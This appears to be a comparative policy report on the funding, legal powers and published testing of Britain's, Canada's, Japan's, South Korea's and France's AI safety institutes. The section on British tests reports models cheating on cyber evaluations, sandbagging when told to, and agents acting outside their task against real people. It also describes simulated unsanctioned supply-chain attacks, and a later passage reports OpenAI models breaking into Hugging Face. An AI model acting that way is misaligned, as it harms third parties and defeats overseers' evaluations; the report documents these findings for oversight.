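Britain's institute has a funding promise that runs to 2030, South Korea's has an article in a statute, and France's has neither. None of the five can force a developer to hand over a model, so they hardly differ in legal powers. They differ more in funding, but the published totals are a poor guide to how much. South Korea's is the only institute with a plain figure for what it received in one ordinary year, and a lawmaker had to obtain that figure from the ministry.

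### Five institutes on one scale

The dollar sums below use four exchange rates. The pound rate, about US$1.34, is the one Hürriyet Daily News used in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* to convert the British institute's new funding in October 2026. The Canadian dollar rate, 80 US cents, is the one McLauchlan (2026) used for a venture fund in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. It is a round number and probably overstates the Canadian sums by about a tenth. The yen rate, 149 to the dollar, is derived from the pound rate in Japan's basic plan, and the won rate, 1,478 to the dollar, is the one MLex used for South Korea's 2026 budget. "Unknown" means that neither the governments' announcements nor the surveys discussed later give the figure.

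| | United Kingdom | Canada | Japan | South Korea | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding sum and term | £100 million for the taskforce of 2023, term unknown | C$50 million over five years | Unknown; first known sum is ¥380 million (extra budget, fiscal 2024) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Annual sum in US$ | Unknown; 161 million extra announced in October 2026, term unknown | About 8 million | 59 million, from one extra budget (fiscal 2025) | 6 million (2026) | Unknown |
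| Staff | About 200 | Unknown | 31 (April 2026), some with other posts | 7 in the evaluation office (September 2026), total unknown | Unknown; they work for the member bodies |
| Funding channel | Government research and development budget | Innovation ministry, then CIFAR (contribution agreement) and the National Research Council (memorandum) | Cabinet Office, then METI, then IPA, then contractors | Science ministry, through ETRI | Member bodies, with support from France 2030 |
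| Condition for renewal | Yearly to 2030, if the institute shows it still needs the money | New decision when the five years end | New budget decision each year | New budget decision each year | Unknown |
| Legal basis | None | None | None of its own | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | None |
| Power to compel information or block a release | None; a bill would let the government inspect companies | None | None; companies must cooperate with the government but face no fines | None; the largest developers must report to the ministry | None; the EU's AI Office has powers over developers |

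The British headcount comes from the Japanese institute, which cited it to show how far behind Britain it was. Japan's extra budget is nearly US$2 million per staff member, so most of the money has to go to contractors and equipment. South Korea's institute had about a tenth as much money for 2026.

British ministers promised their safety institute a yearly sum on top of the initial investment. Araujo and colleagues recorded the funding as "£100 million until 2030", which looks like a total for seven years. That total would be about £14 million a year, or some £70,000 for each of 200 people, before any spending on computers.

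### Two percent in Canada, twenty in Britain

The Canadian government presented the institute in its 2024 budget as part of a C$2.4 billion AI package. The institute's C$50 million, or C$10 million a year for five years, is 2.1 percent of the package. The CIFAR research programme receives about C$27 million of the institute's money (54 percent), or C$5.4 million a year. The ministry's office and the National Research Council share the rest, about C$4.6 million a year.

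The institute's share barely changed two years later, under a different prime minister. The June 2026 strategy gave it another C$50 million, which is 2.2 percent of the total reported in *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (Riehl, 2026). The same strategy gave the three research institutes C$130 million to turn AI research into businesses. Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* describes the new C$50 million as money to expand the safety institute. If it runs over five years alongside the first sum, the institute will have C$20 million in each year of overlap. If ministers meant it to fund the institute past 2029, the annual figure will stay at C$10 million.

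The British institute's extra £120 million is part of a package for which the government published no total. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) adds up the listed items to £621 million, of which the institute's share is 19 percent. Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) gives a total of £600 million, of which it is 20 percent. The institute's share is 29 percent of the four security items alone, and 15 percent of the package if the model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic are included. One item on the list runs for three years, while the institute's has no stated term. Spread over three years, £120 million would be about US$54 million a year.

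Most of the gap between the British safety institute's 20 percent share of its funding package and the Canadian institute's 2 percent comes from what each government included in the package. Canada's included C$2 billion for computing, and without it the institute's share rises from 2.1 to 12.5 percent. Britain's included no supercomputer. The same effect appears on a larger scale in South Korea, where removing a single order of advanced chips from the proposed 2027 budget cuts the ratio of computing and model spending to safety spending from 224 to 84.

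Computing hardware dominates comparisons of AI budgets because the machines for training and running large models cost billions, while an evaluation team mostly needs salaries and enough machines to run models that others have trained. A government could double its testing staff without visibly changing the safety share of its AI budget, or halve that share by buying chips without leaving the testers worse off. The testers might even gain if they could use the new hardware. Britain's institute, for example, has priority on publicly funded computers whose cost is not in its own budget.

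The institutes also use people and equipment that other bodies pay for. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada told its minister that the Canadian institute's model was "designed to leverage existing resources and partnerships", and all of France's evaluators are on other bodies' payrolls. The institutes therefore cost more than the sums in the table, but outsiders cannot work out how much more.

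Announced money may also arrive late or not at all. CIFAR's awards in the programme's first year came to less than half of what an even yearly split of the funding would give, though some of the rest pays for staff scientists. French auditors found a similar gap in the second phase of the national AI strategy. No auditor has published a comparable check on any of the five safety institutes. Until one does, a count of testers and servers, like the one for South Korea, is a better measure than an announced sum.

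### What the surveys of 2024 found

Araujo and colleagues wrote the standard comparison in October 2024. They counted an institute in the "first wave" if it was a technical body inside government, had a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI, and had no regulatory powers. Britain, the United States and Japan qualified. They called Canada's planned institute "potentially similar" and described France's as a possible new trend, because the French government put innovation alongside safety. Their comparison did not yet include South Korea.

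Japan's institute was a poor fit for the small body free of heavy procedure that Araujo and colleagues had described, because its many layers of governance slowed it down. Their forecast for France has also been wrong, at least so far, since INESIA's first published work was mainly about national security. Canada's institute became largely a funder of research, although they had listed evaluations as its activity.

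The warning about industry from Araujo and colleagues has held up better. British and American evaluators got early access to models by staying close to the companies. Araujo and colleagues reported worries that officials might become reluctant to hold their partners to account, and that a working voluntary arrangement might reduce support for legislation. They recommended publishing more and leaving regulation to other agencies, though they granted that putting the experts inside a regulator could make the rules technically sounder.

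Ties between governments and AI companies have since become closer. OpenAI and Anthropic are giving credits to a British government laboratory, Canada's government has arranged to use Cohere's products, and South Korea's ministry is buying services from firms in the institute's consortium. British evidence on the appetite for legislation is mixed. Ministers delayed the promised bill while voluntary access continued, but a parliamentary committee later cited the weakness of voluntary access as a reason to legislate.

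*The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a brief from about September 2024 by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, covered money in more detail. It drew on published documents and interviews with institute staff. It separated institutes that governments had built from scratch, such as Britain's, from those formed from existing bodies, such as Singapore's, and suggested that the new ones moved faster. These categories are rough, since the brief counted Japan's institute as new although it sits inside an agency founded in 1970.

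Araujo and colleagues took all their funding figures except Canada's from the think tank that published the brief, so the brief is not an independent check on their work. Both sources listed the funding of the Japanese and French institutes as unclear. Japan's has since become much clearer, but France's has not.

The Centre for Future Generations also reported that some companies said they had chosen to work with the British institute because it did the best work. This is the best argument for doing without legal powers, since it suggests that an institute can gain access by being competent. But the evidence is anecdotal and comes from firms with a reason to be polite. It also covers a period before any evaluator had publicly told one of them to hold back a product. The brief said Labour's promised regulation might change these relationships. More than two years later, Parliament had still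 not passed such a law.

Membership of the international network was an even weaker sign of capacity. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), written just before the network's first meeting, lists France and South Korea among the ten initial members, though neither had opened an institute yet.

### What later surveys added

Kore and Dhawan wrote *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* after the Paris summit of February 2025, when the British institute had just changed its name. They worried about whether governments would keep funding the institutes, especially in smaller countries, and about staffing, since AI companies pay far more. They reported that some institutes had tried joint appointments with universities and sabbaticals from industry. Japan's institute borrowed staff from companies but still had a shortage.

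A year later, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rated the British institute's accountability as adequate because it publishes its evaluation reports and testing software. It also found that access still depended on the companies and that no frontier AI bill had passed by early 2026. The main change since then is the inspection clause that ministers added to their cybersecurity bill that October. The clause was not yet law at the start of December.

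Schwab and colleagues have done the most detailed work on powers, coding the legal texts of 20 jurisdictions, up to 30 July 2026, provision by provision. They found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, in 16 jurisdictions, but only six were in binding law. In 90 of the 136, the party being tested runs, or may run, the test itself. Eleven jurisdictions had an evaluation body, and only the EU's could act on its findings.

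The paper is inconsistent about South Korea. According to its abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU puts a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but its detailed findings count Article 30 of the AI Basic Act as one of two binding provisions that apply to the company that built a model. Article 30 deals with certification and, in the usual translation, asks companies to make an effort to obtain it. That is a soft duty inside a binding law, which probably explains the inconsistency. The article gives the safety institute no power to demand a test.

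They also report that Canada has renamed its institute the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute. This may be a mix-up, because the international network now has almost the same name. A Canadian expert told them that the National Research Council had recently advertised for staff to evaluate frontier models. If it goes ahead, this hiring would matter more than the new name, because it would put testers in the part of the Canadian arrangement that the government directs itself.

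Schwab and colleagues group Britain, Japan and Canada as countries where the state does the evaluating and developers take part by agreement. But Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires suppliers to pass a check before release and another after a major update to the model. The guideline binds only companies that sell to the government, and it needed no new law. The governments of Canada and South Korea are also large customers of AI companies, so they could write similar conditions into their contracts.

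Yes-or-no surveys miss most of these differences. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (November 2026) assesses a country's research capacity partly by whether it has a national safety institute or research programme and whether the government has set up dedicated funding. A country with six testers and five servers can meet both conditions, and so can one with 200 staff.

### Who decides next year's money

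No government has given its safety institute both a statute that protects its existence and a multi-year funding promise. Article 12 of South Korea's AI Basic Act allows the science minister to operate a safety institute but does not require it, so ministers could close the institute without a vote in the National Assembly. The Act does not set a budget, and ministers gave the institute about US$6 million for 2026. British ministers promised their institute money to 2030, but they decide whether it still needs the money, and no law stops them from changing its tasks.

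They have used that freedom to make changes that needed no vote. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counts two shifts of mandate in 15 months. Kore and Dhawan noted smaller changes on the institute's public pages after the renaming, where "societal impacts" became "societal resilience" and references to unequal outcomes disappeared.

Canada's arrangement protects the researchers better than it protects the institute. CIFAR can plan its grants to the end of its contribution agreement, but ministers can reorganise the institute whenever they like because it is an office in their own ministry. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada delivers most of its older AI strategy through the same kind of agreement, and CIFAR's funding for chairs and training under that strategy lasts ten years, to 2031. The safety money was for five years, and the shorter guarantee matters to a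 scientist deciding whether to build a group around safety.

Japan's institute is the most exposed to yearly funding decisions of those with known budgets. Nearly all of its known money has come from extra budgets, which ministers draw up to meet needs that arise during the year. These budgets also allowed its funding to grow 23-fold in a single year, which a fixed multi-year settlement might have prevented. So far, yearly decisions have mostly increased funding. Britain and Canada have added to their institutes' funds, and South Korea has raised its wider safety spending.

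These increases came while AI incidents were in the news and heads of government were making speeches about them. Nobody has yet seen what ministers do when attention moves elsewhere, or when an institute publishes a finding that embarrasses a company they fund.

Kore and Dhawan suggested that institutes might diversify their income, including with contributions from industry. Industry contributions would make them less dependent on ministers but more dependent on the companies they examine. A compulsory levy, like the fees that banks pay their supervisors in some countries, would avoid both problems if the law fixed the rate and no company could withhold its share. It would need legislation that Britain, Canada and France have not passed.

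## What the institutes have tested and published

By late 2026 the British institute was the only one of the five with a long public record of testing named frontier models. The others had mostly published guides, short papers and research they had funded. Money and staff explain part of the difference, but some institutes do work they never publish.

### The record by type

Even the AI Security Institute, the most active tester, writes more about how to test than about how particular models performed. Its blog lists nearly a hundred posts from February 2024 to the end of October 2026, and fewer than a dozen are mainly about named models. Most of the others describe methods, software, grants, partnerships or research on how people use AI.

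| Institute | Tests of named models | Methods and software | Guidance | Research grants | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (2024); Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Inspect, a free testing framework; ControlArena; SandboxEscapeBench | Principles for testing safeguards | 20 systemic safety grants; 60 alignment projects | Frontier AI Trends Report; letter to the prime minister |
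| Canada | Reliability study of 11 models, by the Vector Institute | Projects with the National Research Council | Paper on what evaluators should disclose | 10 Catalyst Grants; 2 Solution Networks | Review of OpenAI's safety protocols |
| Japan | None by April 2026 | Automatic checking tool, from contractors | Guides to evaluation, red-teaming (testing by attack) and data quality | Not among its tasks | National status reports |
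| South Korea | A Kakao system; models in a state-funded programme, with few results published | Agreements with developers on tests in Korean | Safety framework planned with its consortium | Unknown | Unknown |
| France | Unknown | Technical report on evaluating AI in cybersecurity | Paper on testing with few resources | €13.5 million programme, run by Inria | Unknown |

Official descriptions of the institutes can give a different impression from their public output. The OECD's *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026) lists technical evaluation of advanced models first among three core activities, ahead of developing test methods and international coordination. The Canadian institute's public output up to then was mostly grants and research.

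### Two years of British tests

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is the fullest account of what Britain's AI Security Institute has found. The institute had studied more than 30 systems since November 2023, and the report focuses on language models released between 2022 and October 2025. The tests covered cyberattack skills, chemistry and biology, autonomous work, abilities that could help a model escape human control, companies' safeguards, and effects on society. Staff normally ran each task ten times on each model, since a model may succeed once and then fail.

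The institute developed two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on biology and one on chemistry. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 percent on the biology set and 48 percent on the chemistry set. Models first beat the experts in 2024, and by late 2025 the best ones were ahead by up to 60 percent.

Answering questions is different from helping with laboratory work, so the testers also studied beginners. People without a scientific background wrote plans for recovering a virus in a laboratory, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The odds ratio doesn't show how many people succeeded in either group, and someone with a workable plan could still fail in the laboratory.

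| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Just over 10% success (early 2024) | 50% (2025) |
| Software tasks that take an expert an hour or more | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | 5% (2023) | 60% (2025) |
| Expert time to break a model's safeguards | Minutes | Several hours, on a model released six months later |

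Only the last row is good news for developers, and it applies to certain kinds of malicious request. The testers still found weaknesses in every system they examined. They also found that models could deliberately underperform when told to, but had not seen any do so spontaneously.

The institute did not rank companies, and it kept the details of the most dangerous tasks secret. It also warned that it may generally underestimate what models can do. The charts follow the best model so far, so their lines never fall, which makes progress look smoother than it was. Ministers said the report was "not intended to make policy recommendations", according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), they described its purpose as cutting through hype and misinformation.

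Some results were soon out of date. In December 2025 the testers estimated that the length of cyber tasks a model could finish alone was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026 they reported that it was doubling every few months and that the doubling was getting faster.

In July the UK institute showed that test results also depend on how much computing power the evaluator uses, because an AI agent solves harder tasks when given more. A test that uses too little can therefore make a dangerous model look safe. The institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

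Tests of individual models in 2026 mostly covered cybersecurity. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. Staff working with the US center found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models. They also found cheating in all of their cyber capability evaluations. In September they reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

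The institute had already had an accident of its own. In August it disclosed that AI agents in a cyber evaluation had taken sustained action against real people. The agents had internet access because an attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs they used it outside the task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reviewed how it designed them. It was able to resume most of the work by 1 October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Later that month it published its analysis of why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued a supply-chain attack in the incident. The episode is a reason to be careful about having more bodies test dangerous models, since a small team with weak security could cause the harm it is looking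 for.

British staff have also kept working on risks outside national security. After the 2025 renaming, which removed bias from the remit, they published studies of chatbots' effects on voters, of AI persuasion and of models that flatter their users. In February 2026 they released a pilot study, made with the government's Future of Work Unit, of how much AI raises workers' productivity, a subject that would have fitted easily into the strategies of 2018.

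The AI Security Institute also uses the adoption argument. In an introduction to its work, it put AI "at the heart" of the government's plan for growth and wrote that the country must deal with the security risks to build public trust and ensure safe adoption. This argument seems to affect how the institute introduces its work, but there is little sign of it in the published results. If it had steered the tests, the results should reassure buyers, but they include findings that every safeguard has a weakness and that a flagship product attacks software suppliers in simulations.

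### Guides, grants and short papers

Japan's institute published its first evaluation guide on 18 September 2024 and a guide to red-teaming a week later, and updated both in March 2025. According to slides by the Japan AI Safety Institute, the evaluation guide covers what to look at when testing an AI system, with example risks, items to check, who should test and when, and a summary of methods. The red-teaming guide covers the team, the timing, the attack plan and how to fix what the team finds.

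These manuals are for companies testing their own systems, so they contain no scores to compare with the British ones. The institute defined its scope as society, governance, AI systems, content and data, which is closer to the reliability and ethics of ordinary products than to severe risks. Its other publications from the period include a guidebook on data quality and a survey of known attacks on AI systems. A good manual may prevent more everyday harm than a test of one frontier model, but only if companies use it, and we can't tell from a list of publications whether they do.

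The Canadian and French institutes each wrote a short paper for the international network in July 2026, and AISI, the British institute, summarised both. The Canadian institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about the purpose and method of a test but withhold details such as test questions on biological or nuclear hazards and successful attacks on safeguards. If published, the questions might help someone do harm, or they might leak into the training of later models, which would then score well without being more capable.

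In the French paper, INESIA advises evaluators with little time or money to decide first who will use the result and which findings would change that person's next step. They should then begin with light tests and go deeper only where something shows up. This is useful advice for an institute without its own staff or budget. INESIA published the paper five months before its first technical report.

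Another kind of output is scientific reports for all governments, where British and Canadian work overlaps. The British institute coordinated the first international report on advanced AI in 2024, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. The secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) included nine of the British institute's staff alongside people from Mila, the Montréal institute that Canada's 2017 strategy had funded. Mila's work on the report is a clearer contribution to safety than most of the Canadian institute's first-year projects, although it does not appear under that institute's name.

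### How an institute gets to see a model

An institute can test a model with published weights without asking permission, as staff in London did with several Chinese systems. To test a closed model, it needs the developer's agreement. The British institute has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, among others. Under such an agreement, a company lets the institute use a version of the model before release, such as a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. The testers then tell the company what they found, and the company decides what to fix and when to launch.

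Ministers have described the results in general terms. In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that the institute had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with before release, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the department's annual report, put the number at "dozens".

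What an institute may publish depends on what the company has agreed to and on what is safe to reveal. Kim Myuhng-joo has promised to publish South Korean results unless the company refuses, which effectively gives the company a veto. The British institute has published unflattering results about its own partners' models, so at least some of its agreements allow criticism.

A refusal has no legal consequence in any of the five countries. The clearest test of the arrangement came on 24 September 2026, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American agencies had tested them. An American official said this was "because they're American companies" and that the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, saying that only some organisations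 in the United States could use it (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

The White House soon changed its mind. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri counted 17 days without that access. They concluded that the institute can no longer take its special access for granted and suggested that it deepen its other work, such as helping British firms that check AI systems.

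The voluntary agreements did not protect the institute during those 17 days, because the companies could hardly ignore a request from the American government. A British law might not have protected it either. If the law had required OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over their models, they would have had to choose between obeying it and granting the American request, and they have more to lose in Washington.

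On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, used a similar point to reject compulsory testing, warning that Britain could lose access to technology developed abroad if it legislated alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). But Britain had lost access that autumn without any such law, so staying voluntary did not remove the risk. His argument supports acting with other countries more than it supports not acting.

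The AI Security Institute has kept out of the argument. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the day after the *Telegraph* report, it said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers and wanted to help the industry agree on good practice, which could later become formal standards.

### Grok and the limits of testing

In May 2026 members of Parliament questioned Narayan about voluntary testing, according to the official record reproduced by Westminster Brief. One asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, given warnings that advanced AI could threaten human existence. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour member, said that the institute's analysis of models before release had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary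 approach.

Narayan replied that the law had made "a number of those instances illegal", and that the government would enforce it robustly and was still discussing further policy. He had already told the House that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 let ministers extend rules on illegal content to chatbots that those rules did not yet cover.

Narayan's answer was about punishing illegal images, while Dodds had asked about preventing them. Enforcement may deter other companies, but it came too late for the people in the pictures. Narayan also did not say whether the institute had tested Grok before its release, as Dodds had assumed. If it had not, the case is evidence of a gap in coverage. Otherwise, either the test missed the problem or the company released the product anyway.

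The institute's coverage quite likely has a gap, because it mainly tests language models for risks to security and public safety. Its remit includes AI-made images of child sexual abuse, but sexualised images of adults are further from its main concerns. Compulsory testing, which Dodds seemed to favour, would have helped only if the testers had checked the image tool for this kind of abuse and somebody had the power to delay the release. British law required no such check and gave nobody that power.

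### The network and its new name

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. They were the five countries covered here plus the United States, the European Commission, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. In their mission statement, the members described themselves as technical organisations that aimed to "advance AI safety", help people understand the risks of advanced AI, and suggest solutions to "minimize harm" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

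They also announced the findings of a first joint test and more than US$11 million for research on synthetic content (AI-made text, images and sound), according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet from NIST, the American standards agency. The testers chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights anyone can download, so no company had to grant access. Later exercises covered several languages and, in July 2025, AI agents, where members examined leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats.

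The main purpose of these exercises is to improve methods. If two institutes give the same model the same task and get different scores, they learn that prompts, settings or grading affect the result, and they can agree on how to control for them. Small institutes also get practice they could not get alone. The exercises are much less useful for deciding whether a particular product is safe, and they do not replace access to closed models.

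In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In a press release of 9 December, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government said the new name reflected "evolving priorities", so that the science of measurement could "keep pace with the technology's development". Britain also became the network's coordinator, and Narayan said the mission was to "make trust the foundation of progress". The press release links trust to adoption, jobs and business opportunities, whereas the 2024 mission statement had begun with safety and harm.

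The official reason for the network's new name probably isn't the only one. Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes earlier in 2025, and a network without the word was presumably easier for the American government to stay in. More charitably, the new name may reflect the members' shared work on measurement, since they disagreed about which risks mattered most and several did not want to make policy.

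*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the first product of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science under its new name. Members completed the guide, which is meant for outside evaluators, around their July meeting in Seoul. Its stated aim is to "build trust and support confident adoption". It explains how to run ready-made tests that software grades automatically, often with another language model as the grader.

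The advice is that evaluators should avoid tests on which the best models all score too high to be told apart. They should check a sample of the automatic grades against human judgement, and keep the scoring rules identical for every model even when they vary the prompts. In one example, an evaluator testing a hiring tool has to know whether the employer cares more about missing strong candidates or about letting weak ones through.

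The guide leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents, experiments on whether AI helps people do dangerous things, and tests of how a model tends to behave. British staff rely on these methods for the gravest risks, which suggests that the network moved towards the needs of ordinary buyers. But the guide gives a sensible reason for this: new evaluators will probably begin with automated tests. It also points readers to existing guidance on some of the omitted methods. The network's members have said that their next guides will pay particular attention to agents. If those guides appear and cover dangerous capabilities, the change of name will have mattered less than it seemed to in 2025.

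### What a list of publications misses

The institutes' most valuable work may be finding vulnerabilities that companies then fixed before release, but almost none of it is public. Outsiders cannot tell how serious the flaws were, or whether the companies would have found them anyway. Secrecy is often justified, because a description of a flaw may help attackers use it against other models. But it also leaves the public unable to check the main argument for voluntary access, which comes from ministers and companies who both have an interest in making it.

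Advice to ministers is usually private too. The British directors' letter of November 2026 became public only because the prime minister wanted it to. Outsiders therefore might not be able to tell an institute that regularly persuaded its government to change course from one that nobody listened to. The problem is worst for coordinating bodies such as Japan's, which mostly hold meetings between ministries.

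An institute may also have done more testing than it published. The South Korean institute's staff kept most of their results to themselves before June 2026, so a count of its reports from that period would understate their work. For Japan, the Cabinet Office's admission that the institute could not carry out evaluations is better evidence than the lack of publications.

Publications can also make an institute look better than it is, because staff choose which results to release and a blog post about a partnership takes far less work than a test. How widely others use an institute's work is a better measure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, the British testing software. Nobody has published similar evidence for the Japanese guides or the Canadian grants, which are newer or harder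 to track.

### Host, money and output

Each institute's published work fits its host fairly well. Japan's industrial promotion agency produces guides for companies, Canada's research charity runs research projects, and a French network that a security department helps to steer produced a report on cyberattacks. South Korea's institute tests models that its host's ministry funds. The British institute is the exception, because its parent department had no older testing laboratory for it to copy.

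Whether an institute tests frontier models depends largely on money and staff. Britain's AI Security Institute has priority access to leading models and the staff and computers to test them, whereas the South Korean team has only a handful of testers and servers. The British results suggest that a small computing budget can make a model look weaker than it is, so a poorly funded institute may publish few tests, and those may be misleading.

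Extra funding takes time to produce tests, though. The Japanese institute had barely grown by the spring after its large extra budget. Hiring engineers takes time, and companies gave the British institute access partly because it already had staff who could make good use of it. An institute that starts later has to earn that access while the developers are already working with Britain and the United States.

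## Whether the older strategies explain the limits

Most of the institutes publish work that suits their host bodies, but this doesn't show that national strategies for talent and growth narrowed what the institutes may do. If the strategies had that effect, each institute should work on subjects similar to those in its country's strategy, and a government that never wrote such a strategy should have set up a freer institute. The five countries offer no test of the second prediction because all of them had strategies. The United States, the European Union and Singapore are useful comparisons because their older policies, host bodies and legal powers differ.

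### An American center, a European regulator and a Singaporean laboratory

The American government had no coordinated AI strategy in 2018, and it later put its AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the standards agency. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the new body as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science".

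The center stayed in the same agency and became industry's main government contact for testing, according to NIST (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that Lutnick wanted it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and on foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. NIST hosted two different mandates within about two years, so being housed there can't have determined either one.

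The center has since lost much of its public role. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the center's staff to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026). One director had lasted days that spring, and the next resigned after a few months. By November the center had no permanent head, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House (Associated Press, in ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In September the president had ordered officials to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

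Testing in the United States is still voluntary. The vice-president said in September that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A House committee did advance a bill in June to write the center into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, 2026, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*).

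The European Commission also had a competitiveness strategy. In April 2018 it called for at least €20 billion of public and private investment in AI by the end of 2020. On its *AI Act* page, the Commission still presents the law as both a response to AI's risks and a way to give Europe "a leading role globally".

Despite that strategy, EU lawmakers gave strong powers to the AI Office, which also works on innovation. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order changes, according to the Chinese news outlet Yicai (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

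The Office's capacity is more modest. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Office sent those requests on 24 August. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

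Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. He urged the Office to use its powers more actively. Yicai reported that lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

Singapore's government reused an older body more directly than any of the others. In 2022 it created a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University with S$50 million from its national research plan, according to *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment*, published by IMDA, the agency that promotes and regulates the country's digital economy. The grant began two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The centre was to help industry digitalise, develop products with companies and train 100 research staff.

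On 22 May 2024, during the Seoul summit, IMDA made the Digital Trust Centre Singapore's AI Safety Institute (NTU Singapore, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute*, 2024). According to the institute's *About Us* page, the centre's objectives, which include "a strong core of talent", align with the institute's.

Singapore has the most direct line of any of the cases from a competitiveness programme to a safety institute, yet the institute's subjects go well beyond the programme's. Its staff test models in several languages, have worked with the South Korean institute to study how AI agents leak data, and examine whether people become emotionally dependent on AI. Its government partners have recently turned to frontier AI. IMDA agreed in June 2026 to work with Microsoft on frontier AI safety, according to CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft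 partnership* (2026), and the digital ministry signed an agreement with Anthropic in October.

| | AI strategy by the end of 2018 | Leading developer based there | Power over developers | Access to closed models before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes | Google DeepMind, American-owned | None | Yes, by agreement |
| Canada | Yes | None | None | None known |
| Japan | Yes | None | None | None known |
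| South Korea | Yes | None | None | Not guaranteed |
| France | Yes | None, though Mistral is Europe's strongest contender | None of its own | Unknown |
| United States | None coordinated | Several | None | Yes, by agreement |
| European Union | Yes | None | Yes, since August 2026 | Can demand it |
| Singapore | Only a research programme, begun in 2017; first strategy in November 2019 | None | None known | No priority access to Anthropic's models |

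### Do mandates follow strategies?

The older strategies do not explain the limits on the institutes' legal powers, since a strategy was neither necessary nor sufficient for a weak institute. The American government had no coordinated strategy and gave its institute no powers, while the EU had a growth strategy and gave its AI Office many.

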